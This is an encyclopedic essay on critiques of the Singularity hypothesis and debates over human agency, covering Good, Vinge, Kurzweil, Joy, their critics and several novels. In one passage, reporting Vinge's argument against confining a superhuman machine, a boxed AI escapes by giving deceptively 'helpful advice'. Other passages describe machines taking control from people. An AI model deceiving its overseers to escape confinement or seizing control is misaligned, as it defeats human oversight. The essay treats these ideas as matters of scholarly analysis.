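# Critiques of the Singularity hypothesis from science fiction and technology studies, and the dispute over human agency

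## What the Singularity hypothesis says and what losing agency could mean

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that technological change, driven by machine intelligence, will accelerate past human understanding and control. In the usual telling, engineers build a computer system that matches people at general reasoning. That system, or a successor, then improves such systems better and faster than its makers could, and within years (some say days) machines far more capable than any person decide most of what happens. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its present meaning. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed statement of the idea to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. He made the case at length in *The Coming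 Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

Some of the sharpest critics of the Singularity hypothesis write science fiction. Others work in technology studies, the history, philosophy and sociology of how technologies and societies shape each other. Much of their criticism concerns agency, people's capacity to decide what happens and bring it about. But "the Singularity" can mean at least three different things, and so can "losing agency", so much of the argument addresses claims the other side isn't making.

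### Three versions of the hypothesis

The oldest version comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the passage that made the paper famous, which Vinge quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition when they quote the passage, though it is the only part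 that deals with control.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. The argument doesn't include a date, so his mistaken forecast doesn't weaken it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, compared the chain of improvements to nuclear fission. The chain runs away only if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.1, one initial improvement leads to about 117 in the fiftieth round. If it is 0.9, each round is smaller than the one before, and the chain dies out after a total of ten improvements.

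Vinge's version is about what people can know. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations now reached the unknowable within decades instead of millions of years. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level, and by the same logic nobody can say what a mind well above the human level would do. Vinge thought the Singularity could come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", people joined closely to computers, or biological improvements to the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

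In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, argues from the record of past technology that successive technologies together produce steady exponential growth, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. A single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limit. Another technology then takes over, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculating machines by speed per thousand dollars, from the devices of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these five technologies. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

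Kurzweil also gives a mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows as dW/dt = c₂NV, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. In this model, the Singularity is the period when growth becomes too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow, though it never becomes infinite.

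### Why an objection to one version can miss the others

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people mix these three ideas together. The ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict the world of 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can know what that world will be like. The prediction also conflicts with the intelligence explosion, because progress would no longer keep its old pace once machines were doing the research.

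Objections divide in the same way. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes Good's version. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come near human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. For each billion dollars of research (after inflation), drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s. If research on AI behaves like that, k drops below 1 and the explosion dies out. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the hypothesis need much better evidence than they have given, though he does not claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible.

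If Thorstad is right, Vinge's wall could still exist, because it depends on a gap between human and machine intelligence and not on how fast the gap opened. One machine well past the human level would be enough, even if the next took a century. Thorstad also reports that chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by adding money and people, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. He considers this a textbook case of ideas getting harder to find. Kurzweil's equations already include the added spending as N, and his curve holds for as long as that spending grows. The two disagree here about whether the spending can keep growing, and Thorstad thinks it cannot.

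Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the population growth of the time to an infinite world population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off. The failed projection is a reason to doubt dates extrapolated from growth curves, as Kurzweil's are, and to doubt that an intelligence explosion would last once it had begun. It has no bearing on the first step of Good's argument, that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one.

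Kurzweil is among the critics of Vinge's limit on prediction. He thinks people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity. The chess example also favors his view, since a weak player who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still foresee losing. If Kurzweil is right, Vinge's limit is not absolute, but the claims about an intelligence explosion and accelerating progress are unaffected.

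A few objections challenge the hypothesis more broadly. If machines cannot think, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose argued, Good's machine will never be built, and the trend Kurzweil describes will produce little more than fast hardware. Vinge conceded that in this case there might never be a Singularity.

These distinctions also help in assessing recent claims that the singularity has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that the world was now in the singularity, though he described a continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Both men have a commercial interest in AI. Altman's description fits Kurzweil's curve much better than Good's definition, which requires a machine that surpasses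 every person at every intellectual activity.

### Technological determinism and co-evolution

Scholars in technology studies usually start by asking what drives technological change. Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that social outcomes follow from it. An everyday example is the claim that cities spread into suburbs because engineers learned to build cheap cars, and that hardly anyone chose this outcome.

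Co-evolution is the opposing view, that technology and social institutions shape each other at every stage. Suppose two towns have the same engine technology available. In one, the council requires every new shop to provide parking. Driving to the shops gets easier, more residents buy cars, and at the next election they vote for wider roads. The other council spends its money on trams instead. Its residents want fewer and smaller cars, and the firms that sell to them adjust.

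Kurzweil's essay presents two views of Moore's law. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, held that the law was just a set of industry expectations and goals. If so, the law is partly a self-fulfilling forecast, and the curve is smooth because firms plan and spend to keep it smooth. Kurzweil disagrees. He accepts that every point on his curves stands for a human drama of invention and competition, and finds it remarkable that such chaos adds up to predictable trends. In his account, people make choices, but those choices don't change the overall trend. His model also takes as given a quantity, N, that represents the decisions of companies, governments and customers to spend more each year.

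One milder position in between accepts that people choose, but holds that economic and military competition weeds out those who refuse a useful machine. Another holds that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but very hard to change once it has become a large system with its own factories, jobs and laws. Co-evolution also does not imply that anyone controls the outcome. Councils, drivers and car makers can shape one another for fifty years and produce traffic jams that none of them wanted.

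### Three claims about agency

Disputes about the Singularity and human agency involve three separate claims.

- Loss of control after the event: once superhuman machines exist, people will no longer decide what happens.
- The inevitability claim: no choice that people could realistically make will prevent superhuman machines.
- The discouragement effect: hearing the Singularity story makes people act less, or excuses those who are acting.

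Loss of control is a conditional prediction about machines, and arguments about it depend on what such machines could do and what goals they would have. The inevitability claim is about politics and competition, so the history of bans, treaties and arms races is relevant to it. The discouragement effect is a claim about present-day audiences. Surveys and experiments could test it, and it could be true even if nobody can ever build a superhuman machine.

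Each can hold without the others. Imagine a country where a company says it is a year away from a superhuman machine.

Suppose first that the machine, if built, would take every important decision away from humans. Citizens hear the story, become afraid and press their parliament to shut the project down, which it does. Other countries do the same, and the ban holds. The prediction that the machine would take control from humans was correct, but people could avoid building it, and the story moved them to act.

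Now suppose a ban would only have sent the work abroad, so the machine gets built whatever anyone does. It is docile in Good's sense and does what parliament asks. The citizens were warned early and wrote the rules it works under before it was built. In this case, only the inevitability claim is true.

Or suppose the machine would have obeyed and a ban would have worked, but voters had heard for years that the future was already settled. They ask for nothing, and the company does as it likes. In this case, people have lost a say in what happens only because they were discouraged.

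Writers on all sides conflate these claims, often through how they define the singularity. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the point after which the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. This definition includes loss of control, so any sign that machines are improving themselves then looks like a sign that people will be powerless. Thorstad writes in his introduction that human fate after the singularity depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents, which leaves people a role, but a few pages later he describes the agents as firmly in control of human destiny.

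In *The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher more carefully separates three claims: that an intelligence explosion will happen, that the machines will be unfriendly to people, and that unfriendly machines are inevitable. He also separates intelligence from power, since a very clever machine might have no means of acting on the world. Even so, his reasons for pessimism (the technology is probably feasible, it brings strategic advantage, and people have incentives to build it) are reasons to expect superhuman machines of some kind and don't show that those machines must be unfriendly. His scheme doesn't cover the effect of telling the Singularity story.

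What losing agency means also depends on who counts as "people". Kurzweil writes that progress will literally get out of our control, but also that the intelligence to come will still represent human civilization, because people will have merged with their machines. On his view, people who merge may keep the control that unenhanced people lose. Vinge holds both that competition makes the Singularity unavoidable and that human beings, as the ones who start it, "have the freedom to establish initial conditions". Critics tend to treat these claims as opposites. A critic who accuses him of denying all human choice has misread him, though it is fair to ask how much that freedom matters.

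Critics also move from one claim to another without separating them, most often from the story's effects to whether it is true. Thorstad opens with a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which regretted that people dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI and overlook other problems and opportunities. This complaint is about where people direct their attention, and it is closely related to the discouragement effect. It would be just as fair if the hypothesis were true, so Thorstad has to argue separately, from evidence about growth, that the hypothesis is false.

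## Vernor Vinge's inevitability argument and the novelists' answers

Vinge's 1993 paper opens by forecasting that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". It then argues that nobody could prevent this. That argument is based on rivalry, so it doesn't depend on whether the thirty-year forecast comes true on time.

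Vinge based his forecast mostly on hardware, extending the steady curve of progress in computing. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware, with many false starts. His thirty-year forecast period ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, though his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation from the growth of coal mining in 1904, and later predicted that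 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Of his four routes to the Singularity, Vinge thought that building on human minds should be easier than AI, which requires working out what minds are before constructing one. The Internet, used by people and machines together, was moving fastest. He had hoped that this "intelligence amplification" would also be safer, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, a habit that a machine built from scratch might lack. Amplification also makes the Singularity harder to prevent. It advances with every improvement in how people find and share information, and most of its developers don't recognize it for what it is, so a ban on AI would leave this route open.

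### The argument from competition

Vinge makes his case against prevention in a single paragraph, which comes to this:

1. Superhuman intelligence is technically possible.
2. The way to it runs through advances in automation, each of which gives whoever adopts it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
3. The advantage is so great that if some people forbid an advance, by law or by custom, someone else will get it first.
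4. So if the Singularity can happen, it will.

Vinge admits that superhuman intelligence may prove impossible, and few people would deny that automation usually brings an advantage. His argument depends mainly on the premise that someone else will always go ahead, and he offers no historical case for it. His one example of a ban comes from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which the law forbids machines made in the likeness of the human mind. He also claims that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". It is hard to see who would go ahead in that case, because a government that expects the machine to end its own rule gains nothing by building it first.

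A partial answer in the paper is that nobody may know which advance is the last one. Vinge expects the event to surprise even the researchers who cause it, and imagines them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters". Each step then looks like ordinary, profitable automation with a small chance of disaster.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the rival does. Suppose a company is deciding whether to take such a step. Taking it brings a gain g, but with probability p it sets off the runaway, which costs the company L. If the company holds back, its rival takes the step anyway with probability q. The company then suffers a harm d from falling behind and faces the same risk of a runaway. Going ahead is worth g − pL and holding back is worth −q(d + pL), so going ahead pays when

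g + qd > (1 − q)pL.

Suppose g and d are each 1 and pL is 10. If the company is sure that its rival will hold back (q = 0), the left side is 1 and the right side is 10, so it holds back too. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the rival will go ahead (q = 0.9), the left side is 1.9 and the right side is 1, so it goes ahead, even though it fears the machine as much as before. Vinge in effect assumes that q is always close to 1. Treaties and inspections are attempts to lower q, and the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are relevant to whether anything can lower it.

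Vinge also rejects proposals to make the machine safe, partly because of competition. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had argued that people could physically confine a superhuman machine or build rules into it and still use its results. Against confinement, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He thinks rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favor the dangerous version. This is less convincing than his argument about bans, because customers also compete, and a machine that ignores its owner's instructions would be of little use to them.

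### From the 1983 article to the 2007 talk

The competition argument was new in 1993. In his 1983 *Omni* article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge asserted that "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Fisher and Severini note that he then thought nobody could yet predict the process leading there, and that the process was "not important". Ten years later he attributed it to people competing with one another. This gave his opponents a claim they could dispute, since laws and treaties sometimes change how people compete.

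He later put more stress on the "if". Elon University quotes him calling his vision "very narrow", claiming only that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed the Singularity as one of several scenarios, calling it "the scenario I've been peddling for a long time". In the scenario listed before it, hardware and software settle into an equilibrium, and programming consists of digging through old code or reinventing what already exists.

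In a talk to the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that one plausible cause would be that programmers never work out how to write the software. In this scenario, large projects fail however much money goes into them. Customers stop asking for faster chips that nobody can exploit, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without having reached a physical limit. Vinge imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 still asking where the Singularity is. He sketched three futures after this "Age of Failed Dreams": a return to nuclear standoff, a long golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. He feared that the last was much more plausible than the golden age, but he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

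In these futures, people fail to build superhuman machines or a disaster gets in the way, but they never decide against building them. The talk therefore casts doubt on whether the machines are possible and leaves the argument about competition unchanged. Vinge says that a Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition", whereas without one, planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal. He recommended research into longer lives and cheaper access to space, so that self-sufficient settlements could survive a catastrophe on Earth.

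### Belief in the forecast as a cause of the race

Fisher and Severini, government scholars at Georgetown University, find three mechanisms in Vinge's 1993 paper: constant acceleration, an intelligence explosion, and the desire for competitive advantage. The philosopher David Chalmers had described two, an intelligence explosion and a "speed explosion", to which Fisher and Severini want to add a "competition explosion". They class Vinge as a "strong transformationalist", someone who is certain that AI will transform society. Their example of the weaker position is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks such a change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

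They then apply the competition argument to the people who believe it. Anyone who thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) is bound to arrive has a strong reason to build it first. If it does become inevitable, they conclude, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Doubt gives governments and companies some room to influence its development. In the inequality above, a company that accepts the inevitability claim sets q close to 1 and goes ahead, and its rivals, seeing this, set q close to 1 too, which is how the forecast would become self-fulfilling.

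The reasoning about incentives is sound, but Fisher and Severini do not trace any company's decision back to the forecast. A company that thinks the machine is achievable and hugely profitable also has reason to race even if it believes that a treaty could stop everyone tomorrow. If that explains the race, the belief in inevitability adds little, and weakening it would slow nobody down. The Long Now Foundation claims more broadly that the prospect of a Singularity changes behavior whether or not one occurs. It says people start to glorify speed, and conduct they might once have called reckless becomes "swift and decisive action". That may well be true of parts of the computer industry, but the claim describes a mood and is not backed by measurements.

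### What three novels leave people to decide

The Singularity also made Vinge's own work as a novelist harder. A novelist can describe a superhuman mind from the outside, but has to invent every plan it makes. In the passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, Vinge says that realistic stories about an interstellar future have become impossible, and that a writer who wants to go more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war on the way to keep the world intelligible. Not everyone agreed that posthumans would be so hard to understand. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the question on an email list for nearly two weeks, with Vinge taking part.

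Vinge's own solution, in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), is to make the laws of physics vary across the galaxy. Near the center even human-level thought fails, in a wide band that includes Earth no superhuman mind can exist, and only at the outer edge do godlike intelligences, called Powers, arise. This lets Vinge keep spaceships, traders and ordinary characters in the same story as minds he cannot portray. The plot begins when human researchers at the edge open an ancient archive and wake a malevolent Power that enslaves whole civilizations. A few people carry the countermeasure to a remote planet, where one of them sets it off. The band that includes Earth then expands over the enemy and over countless inhabited worlds that had nothing to do with the war. Humans thus make the decisions that release the Power and stop it, though they did not design the countermeasure and barely understand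 it.

Charles Stross, who does not expect a Singularity, follows one family through it in *Accelerando* (2005). Early in the book, people can still use the law for their own ends. Manfred Macx gives away inventions for a living, and his daughter Amber escapes her mother by becoming the slave of a company that exists for her benefit. Later, the successors of today's software and corporations take the inner planets apart to make computers, and trade with one another in an economy that no human can join without ceasing to be recognizably human. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) calls the result a rationality "incomprehensible to mere humans", and quotes Manfred's lament that "Not everything has changed – only the important stuff." The surviving people hold an election mainly about whether to flee the solar system, but they govern themselves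 only in places that the machines have not yet wanted. Utopia or Dystopia's *Accelerando II* complains that the novel raises the risks and philosophical questions of the Singularity without grappling with them. That is fair if the reader wants advice, but the novel gives a fairly definite answer about human agency by showing the family able to decide less and less.

Ken MacLeod's novels leave people the most to decide. In *The Stone Canal* (1996), quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a speaker promises that "The day will come when we control the Singularity", as people learned to control fire. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), the SF Encyclopedia records, a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". This later novel tests the promise of control. Uploaded minds have left humanity behind and settled on Jupiter, where most of them went mad, and their descendants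 are now recovering. Even after this Singularity, humans have a choice: an elite force from a socialist society, which has watched the planet for generations, must decide whether to talk to its inhabitants or commit genocide by bombarding them with comets. The narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, denies that they are conscious and favors the comets.

MacLeod's humans can hold their own only because his posthumans went mad for long enough to let humanity arm itself. Vinge had to invent a law of physics. Stross uses neither device, and his humans run away. The novels therefore give little support to the idea that people could hold their own against superhuman machines at full strength. They do show several ways the machines might fall short of full strength, which Vinge's paper hardly considers. The novelist Bruce Sterling questioned such devices. ArtLung's *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*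 transcribes a passage in which he asked why writers were using a grand mathematical notion as a source of "plot coupons", with leftover pieces of the Singularity bending the story like the gods at Troy.

### Sterling's talk and the critics of capitalism

The remark comes from *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole*, a talk Sterling (2004) gave to the Long Now Foundation. He treated the idea as both a threat to reduce and a fantasy to mock. He said that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. Computer networks had accelerated wildly, but water networks had not, and water was running short. He argued that believers left "intelligence" undefined, which made it easy "to divide by zero" and get infinite speed. He also said that the Singularity had no business model, an objection that has dated badly now that selling AI is a large industry.

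Sterling's main complaint was that the idea made its admirers lazy. He thought they saw no need to motivate voters, raise funds or persuade the press when a mathematician had drawn a smooth line on a graph. This is an early statement of the discouragement effect, which he based on his acquaintance with the people concerned. It applies mainly to those who look forward to the event. Sterling's own list of reactions included a "resistance" that wanted to give up selected technologies, and he sympathized with it because the industrialization of human thought worried him.

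One listener, writing on MetaFilter's *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), took Sterling's key point to be that the theory assumes many people and institutions will let a Singularity happen. Sterling suggested what they might do instead. Scientists could give their highest honors for restraint, with a "Relinquishment Nobel". Commerce could destroy the prestige of research by turning scientists into mercenaries. Or, after some new technology had destroyed a few cities, a world government could use intense surveillance to hunt down its inventors and imprison them in Guantanamo. Prizes and lost prestige might reduce the number of researchers, but they would not stop a government that wanted a weapon, so Vinge's argument that someone else would get there first would still hold. A world government could stop it, which gave Sterling an answer to the competition argument, but almost nobody would vote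 for such a government.

He also doubted that people living after a Singularity would feel that they were "post" anything. He expected several Singularities, on different schedules, and thought most of life would be banal. Terry Bisson, another science-fiction writer, argues in an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine that the Singularity has already happened. The people who lived through it were born into a world lit by fire and pulled by horses, and died in one where no two cities were more than a long day's journey apart. Bisson thinks the pace of change is now slowing. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) likewise identifies the Singularity with the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. These comparisons count against the claim that very fast change must leave people powerless, since parliaments and trade unions grew during that period. They don't affect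 Good's argument, which depends on machines designing better machines, something steam engines never did.

Literary scholars have asked why the story appeals to people now. According to Strange Horizons, Steven Shaviro's essay in *Red Planets*, a collection on science fiction and Marxism, calls the imminent Singularity "a fantasy of finance capital", in which everyone becomes rich and nobody has to change society first. He uses *Accelerando* to show what the fantasy omits. In that novel, the Singularity leaves people prey to corporate AIs with an insatiable appetite for "computational surplus value", an adaptation of Marx's term for what workers produce beyond their wages. Raulerson, in *Singularities*, treats the idea more broadly as a metaphor that gives shape to a range of end-of-the-world fears and hopes, and reads the novels alongside transhumanist movements, economic theory and consumer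 gadgets.

A hostile review of the collection, *'Red Planets' by Mark Bould and China Miéville (eds)*, argues that the method is empty because the essays set a story beside a theory, note the parallels, and conclude only that books reflect the concerns of their period. Another weakness is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Even if investors love the Singularity because it flatters them, the machines may still arrive.

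The reading bears on Vinge's assumption that the Singularity is a consequence of "the humans' natural competitiveness". If a particular way of organizing firms and investment drives the race, then the race isn't simply a product of human nature, and people have changed such arrangements before. Shaviro's complaint that the fantasy promises abundance without social change would then also apply to Vinge's forecast, which takes those arrangements for granted. However, the Soviet Union abolished most private investment and still raced to build nuclear weapons. Military rivalry would survive a change in the economy, and Vinge's list of competitive advantages includes military ones.

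### How far the fiction counts as a forecast

Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers felt the first concrete impact of the Singularity, and they have long written about accelerating change. Broderick (2012), himself a science-fiction writer, traces the idea to a 1961 article by G. Harry Stine in the magazine *Analog*, and before that to Robert Heinlein's essay "Where To?", published in *Galaxy* in 1952. But both pieces are about progress in general. Chalmers has remarked that few of the stories cited as forerunners contain a recursive explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. In Greg Bear's "Blood Music", which Vinge cites for the speed of its changes, the changes come from biology. The fiction therefore fits Kurzweil's curve better than Good's argument, and the number of stories is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion because most of them are about something else.

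In 2023, after looking at answers from ChatGPT, the Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth noticed a different gap in the fiction. Novelists had written for decades about the world after superintelligent machines, he observed, but as far as he knew, none had realized that a world of very weak machines would almost certainly come first, with millions of people using them at practically no cost. Vinge is a partial exception, at least outside his novels. In his 1993 paper, he expects automation to take over higher and higher levels of work before the Singularity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he allows for a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. Neither work includes a cheap, fallible machine that anyone can talk to.

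There is a reason other than poor foresight for leaving out the years when machines are weak. An unreliable chatbot makes a poor villain, and Sterling told his audience that in science fiction it is more important to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". But the omission matters for agency, because while the machines are weak, people can try them out, form opinions and make rules. Of the three novels, *Accelerando* comes closest to showing those years. In its opening chapters, no superhuman machine exists yet, Manfred relies on limited software agents, and people can still make the law work for them.

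## Bill Joy's warning and the reply that society was left out

Bill Joy thought people had very little time left to make such rules. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had helped write software that ran much of the early Internet. In 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about people merging with robots. Until then, Joy had regarded robots that could think as science fiction. Alarmed, he described his worries in *Wired*, a magazine that had promoted digital technology for most of a decade.

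### Joy's case for giving up some research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argues that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) are more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but if one microbe or tiny machine escaped and its numbers doubled every hour, there would be about a billion after thirty hours. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas knowledge alone might be enough to use the new technologies, so a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction.

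Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which could make an intelligent robot possible. He saw "only a small step" from there to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He also thought researchers would probably make the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things out of individual molecules, within twenty years.

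Joy quotes a passage from Kurzweil's book that describes how people could lose control without a robot revolt. They let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to run unaided, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. After reading the passage, Joy discovered that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy still saw some merit in the reasoning.

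In his best-known line, Joy says that people are entering the new century "with no plan, no control, no brakes." He doesn't believe it is too late to change course, so he rejects the inevitability claim, but he says nobody is trying yet. His remedy is "relinquishment", which means limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models are the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, covering companies as well as governments, and an ethical code for scientists. The biological weapons precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty, which had no inspection system, and went on making biological weapons in secret.

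### Kurzweil and Dertouzos reject the remedy

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he rejected relinquishing whole fields. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argues that giving up technological advancement in a competitive world would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations." He also calls forgoing a field such as nanotechnology untenable. Many separate projects are pursuing it, and he regards it as the inevitable result of a general trend towards smaller components. He says a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists.

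The economic argument applies to a broader proposal than Joy's. He wanted to stop selected lines of research, and a country can forgo one product without ruining itself. The argument is stronger when the dangerous research is also the most profitable, as Joy feared it would be. Even then, a country loses the most if it stops alone, and a treaty is meant to ensure that others stop too.

Kurzweil also concedes a good deal to Joy by supporting "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example is a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, Eric Drexler's nanotechnology group, against building anything that can replicate in a natural environment. In a related design, a device would not store its own instructions and would have to request them from a central server, which could deny the request. Kurzweil says he and Joy disagree only about how narrowly to target relinquishment. But if researchers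 can follow such a rule, people can prevent at least some of what is technically possible.

Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opposed relinquishment because he thought nobody could tell where technology was going. His column *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) gives examples of inventors who misjudged their own inventions. In 1963 engineers built computers that many people could use at once to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The US military began the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet, to avoid buying more computers. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which wasn't the purpose of either. Dertouzos says that even fifty years later people can't judge whether cars or nuclear power have been good on balance, so they can hardly decide in advance which technologies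 to forgo. He wanted to wait for evidence and stop when danger was imminent.

This is a good reason to distrust verdicts on a whole technology, but governments rarely need one. They banned leaded gasoline, for example, without deciding whether the car was a mistake. Waiting is also a poor policy for the hazard Joy described, because a self-copying organism may have spread widely by the time anyone has clear evidence that it is dangerous. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a printed exchange from January 2001, Dertouzos added that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology stays fairly constant because the ratio of good to evil people does. That doesn't address Joy's worry that each evil person could do far more harm.

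### Tunnel vision and "endism"

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox and director of its Palo Alto research center, and Paul Duguid, a researcher in social and cultural studies at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They expanded the reply with more evidence in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accept that the dangers are real, but argue that Joy sees a technological "juggernaut" clearly and can't see any controls on it because he looks only at the technology.

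They call this tunnel vision. A forecaster picks one technology, extends its progress and leaves out the courts, regulators, customers and neighbors who might change its course. Such forecasters count "1, 2, 3, . . . one million", as if every step after the first few were trivial. Joy's "small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species is one of their examples.

"Endism" is Brown and Duguid's word for the habit of predicting that a new technology will put an end to something old. Pundits had predicted the end of the book, the office, the city and the nation-state, and Joy's title adds humanity. Most endism is cheerful and Joy's is gloomy, but Brown and Duguid think both follow from technological determinism. Optimists and pessimists alike predict the future from the technology, then decide whether they like it. This would explain how *Wired* could move so quickly from euphoria to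 dread. Its writers had no reason to look for ways to restrain technology while they thought it was taking society somewhere wonderful, and they didn't know where to look once they were frightened. Brown and Duguid instead believe that technology and society co-evolve, so they look for those restraints in society.

### Whether gloom disarms people

Brown and Duguid also claim that the debate may be "unintentionally disarming" society with a sense of inescapable gloom, which is a version of the discouragement effect. They offer no example of anyone who gave up after reading Joy, and Joy's own experience suggests that hope can discourage action more than gloom does. He recalls that Drexler's book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, made him feel calm in the 1980s. If utopia was on its way, he "didn't feel pressed to solve so many problems in the present". After he became frightened, he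 wrote his essay, raised the issues at public events and proposed that a scientific academy take them up. This is only one man's recollection, but it is consistent with Bruce Sterling's complaint that the idea of the Singularity made its admirers lazy.

Brown and Duguid accuse Joy of disarming society, but they also say that warnings can help society act. In their first reply, they call the economist Thomas Malthus and the novelist H. G. Wells "self-unfulfilling" prophets because their warnings helped society prevent what they predicted. Both claims can be true if fear moves people to act and a belief that nothing can be done stops them. But then the charge fits Joy badly, since he said there was still time. Brown and Duguid describe his remedy mainly as principled scientists refusing to do dangerous work. They leave out the treaties and inspections he proposed, which are close to what they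 recommend.

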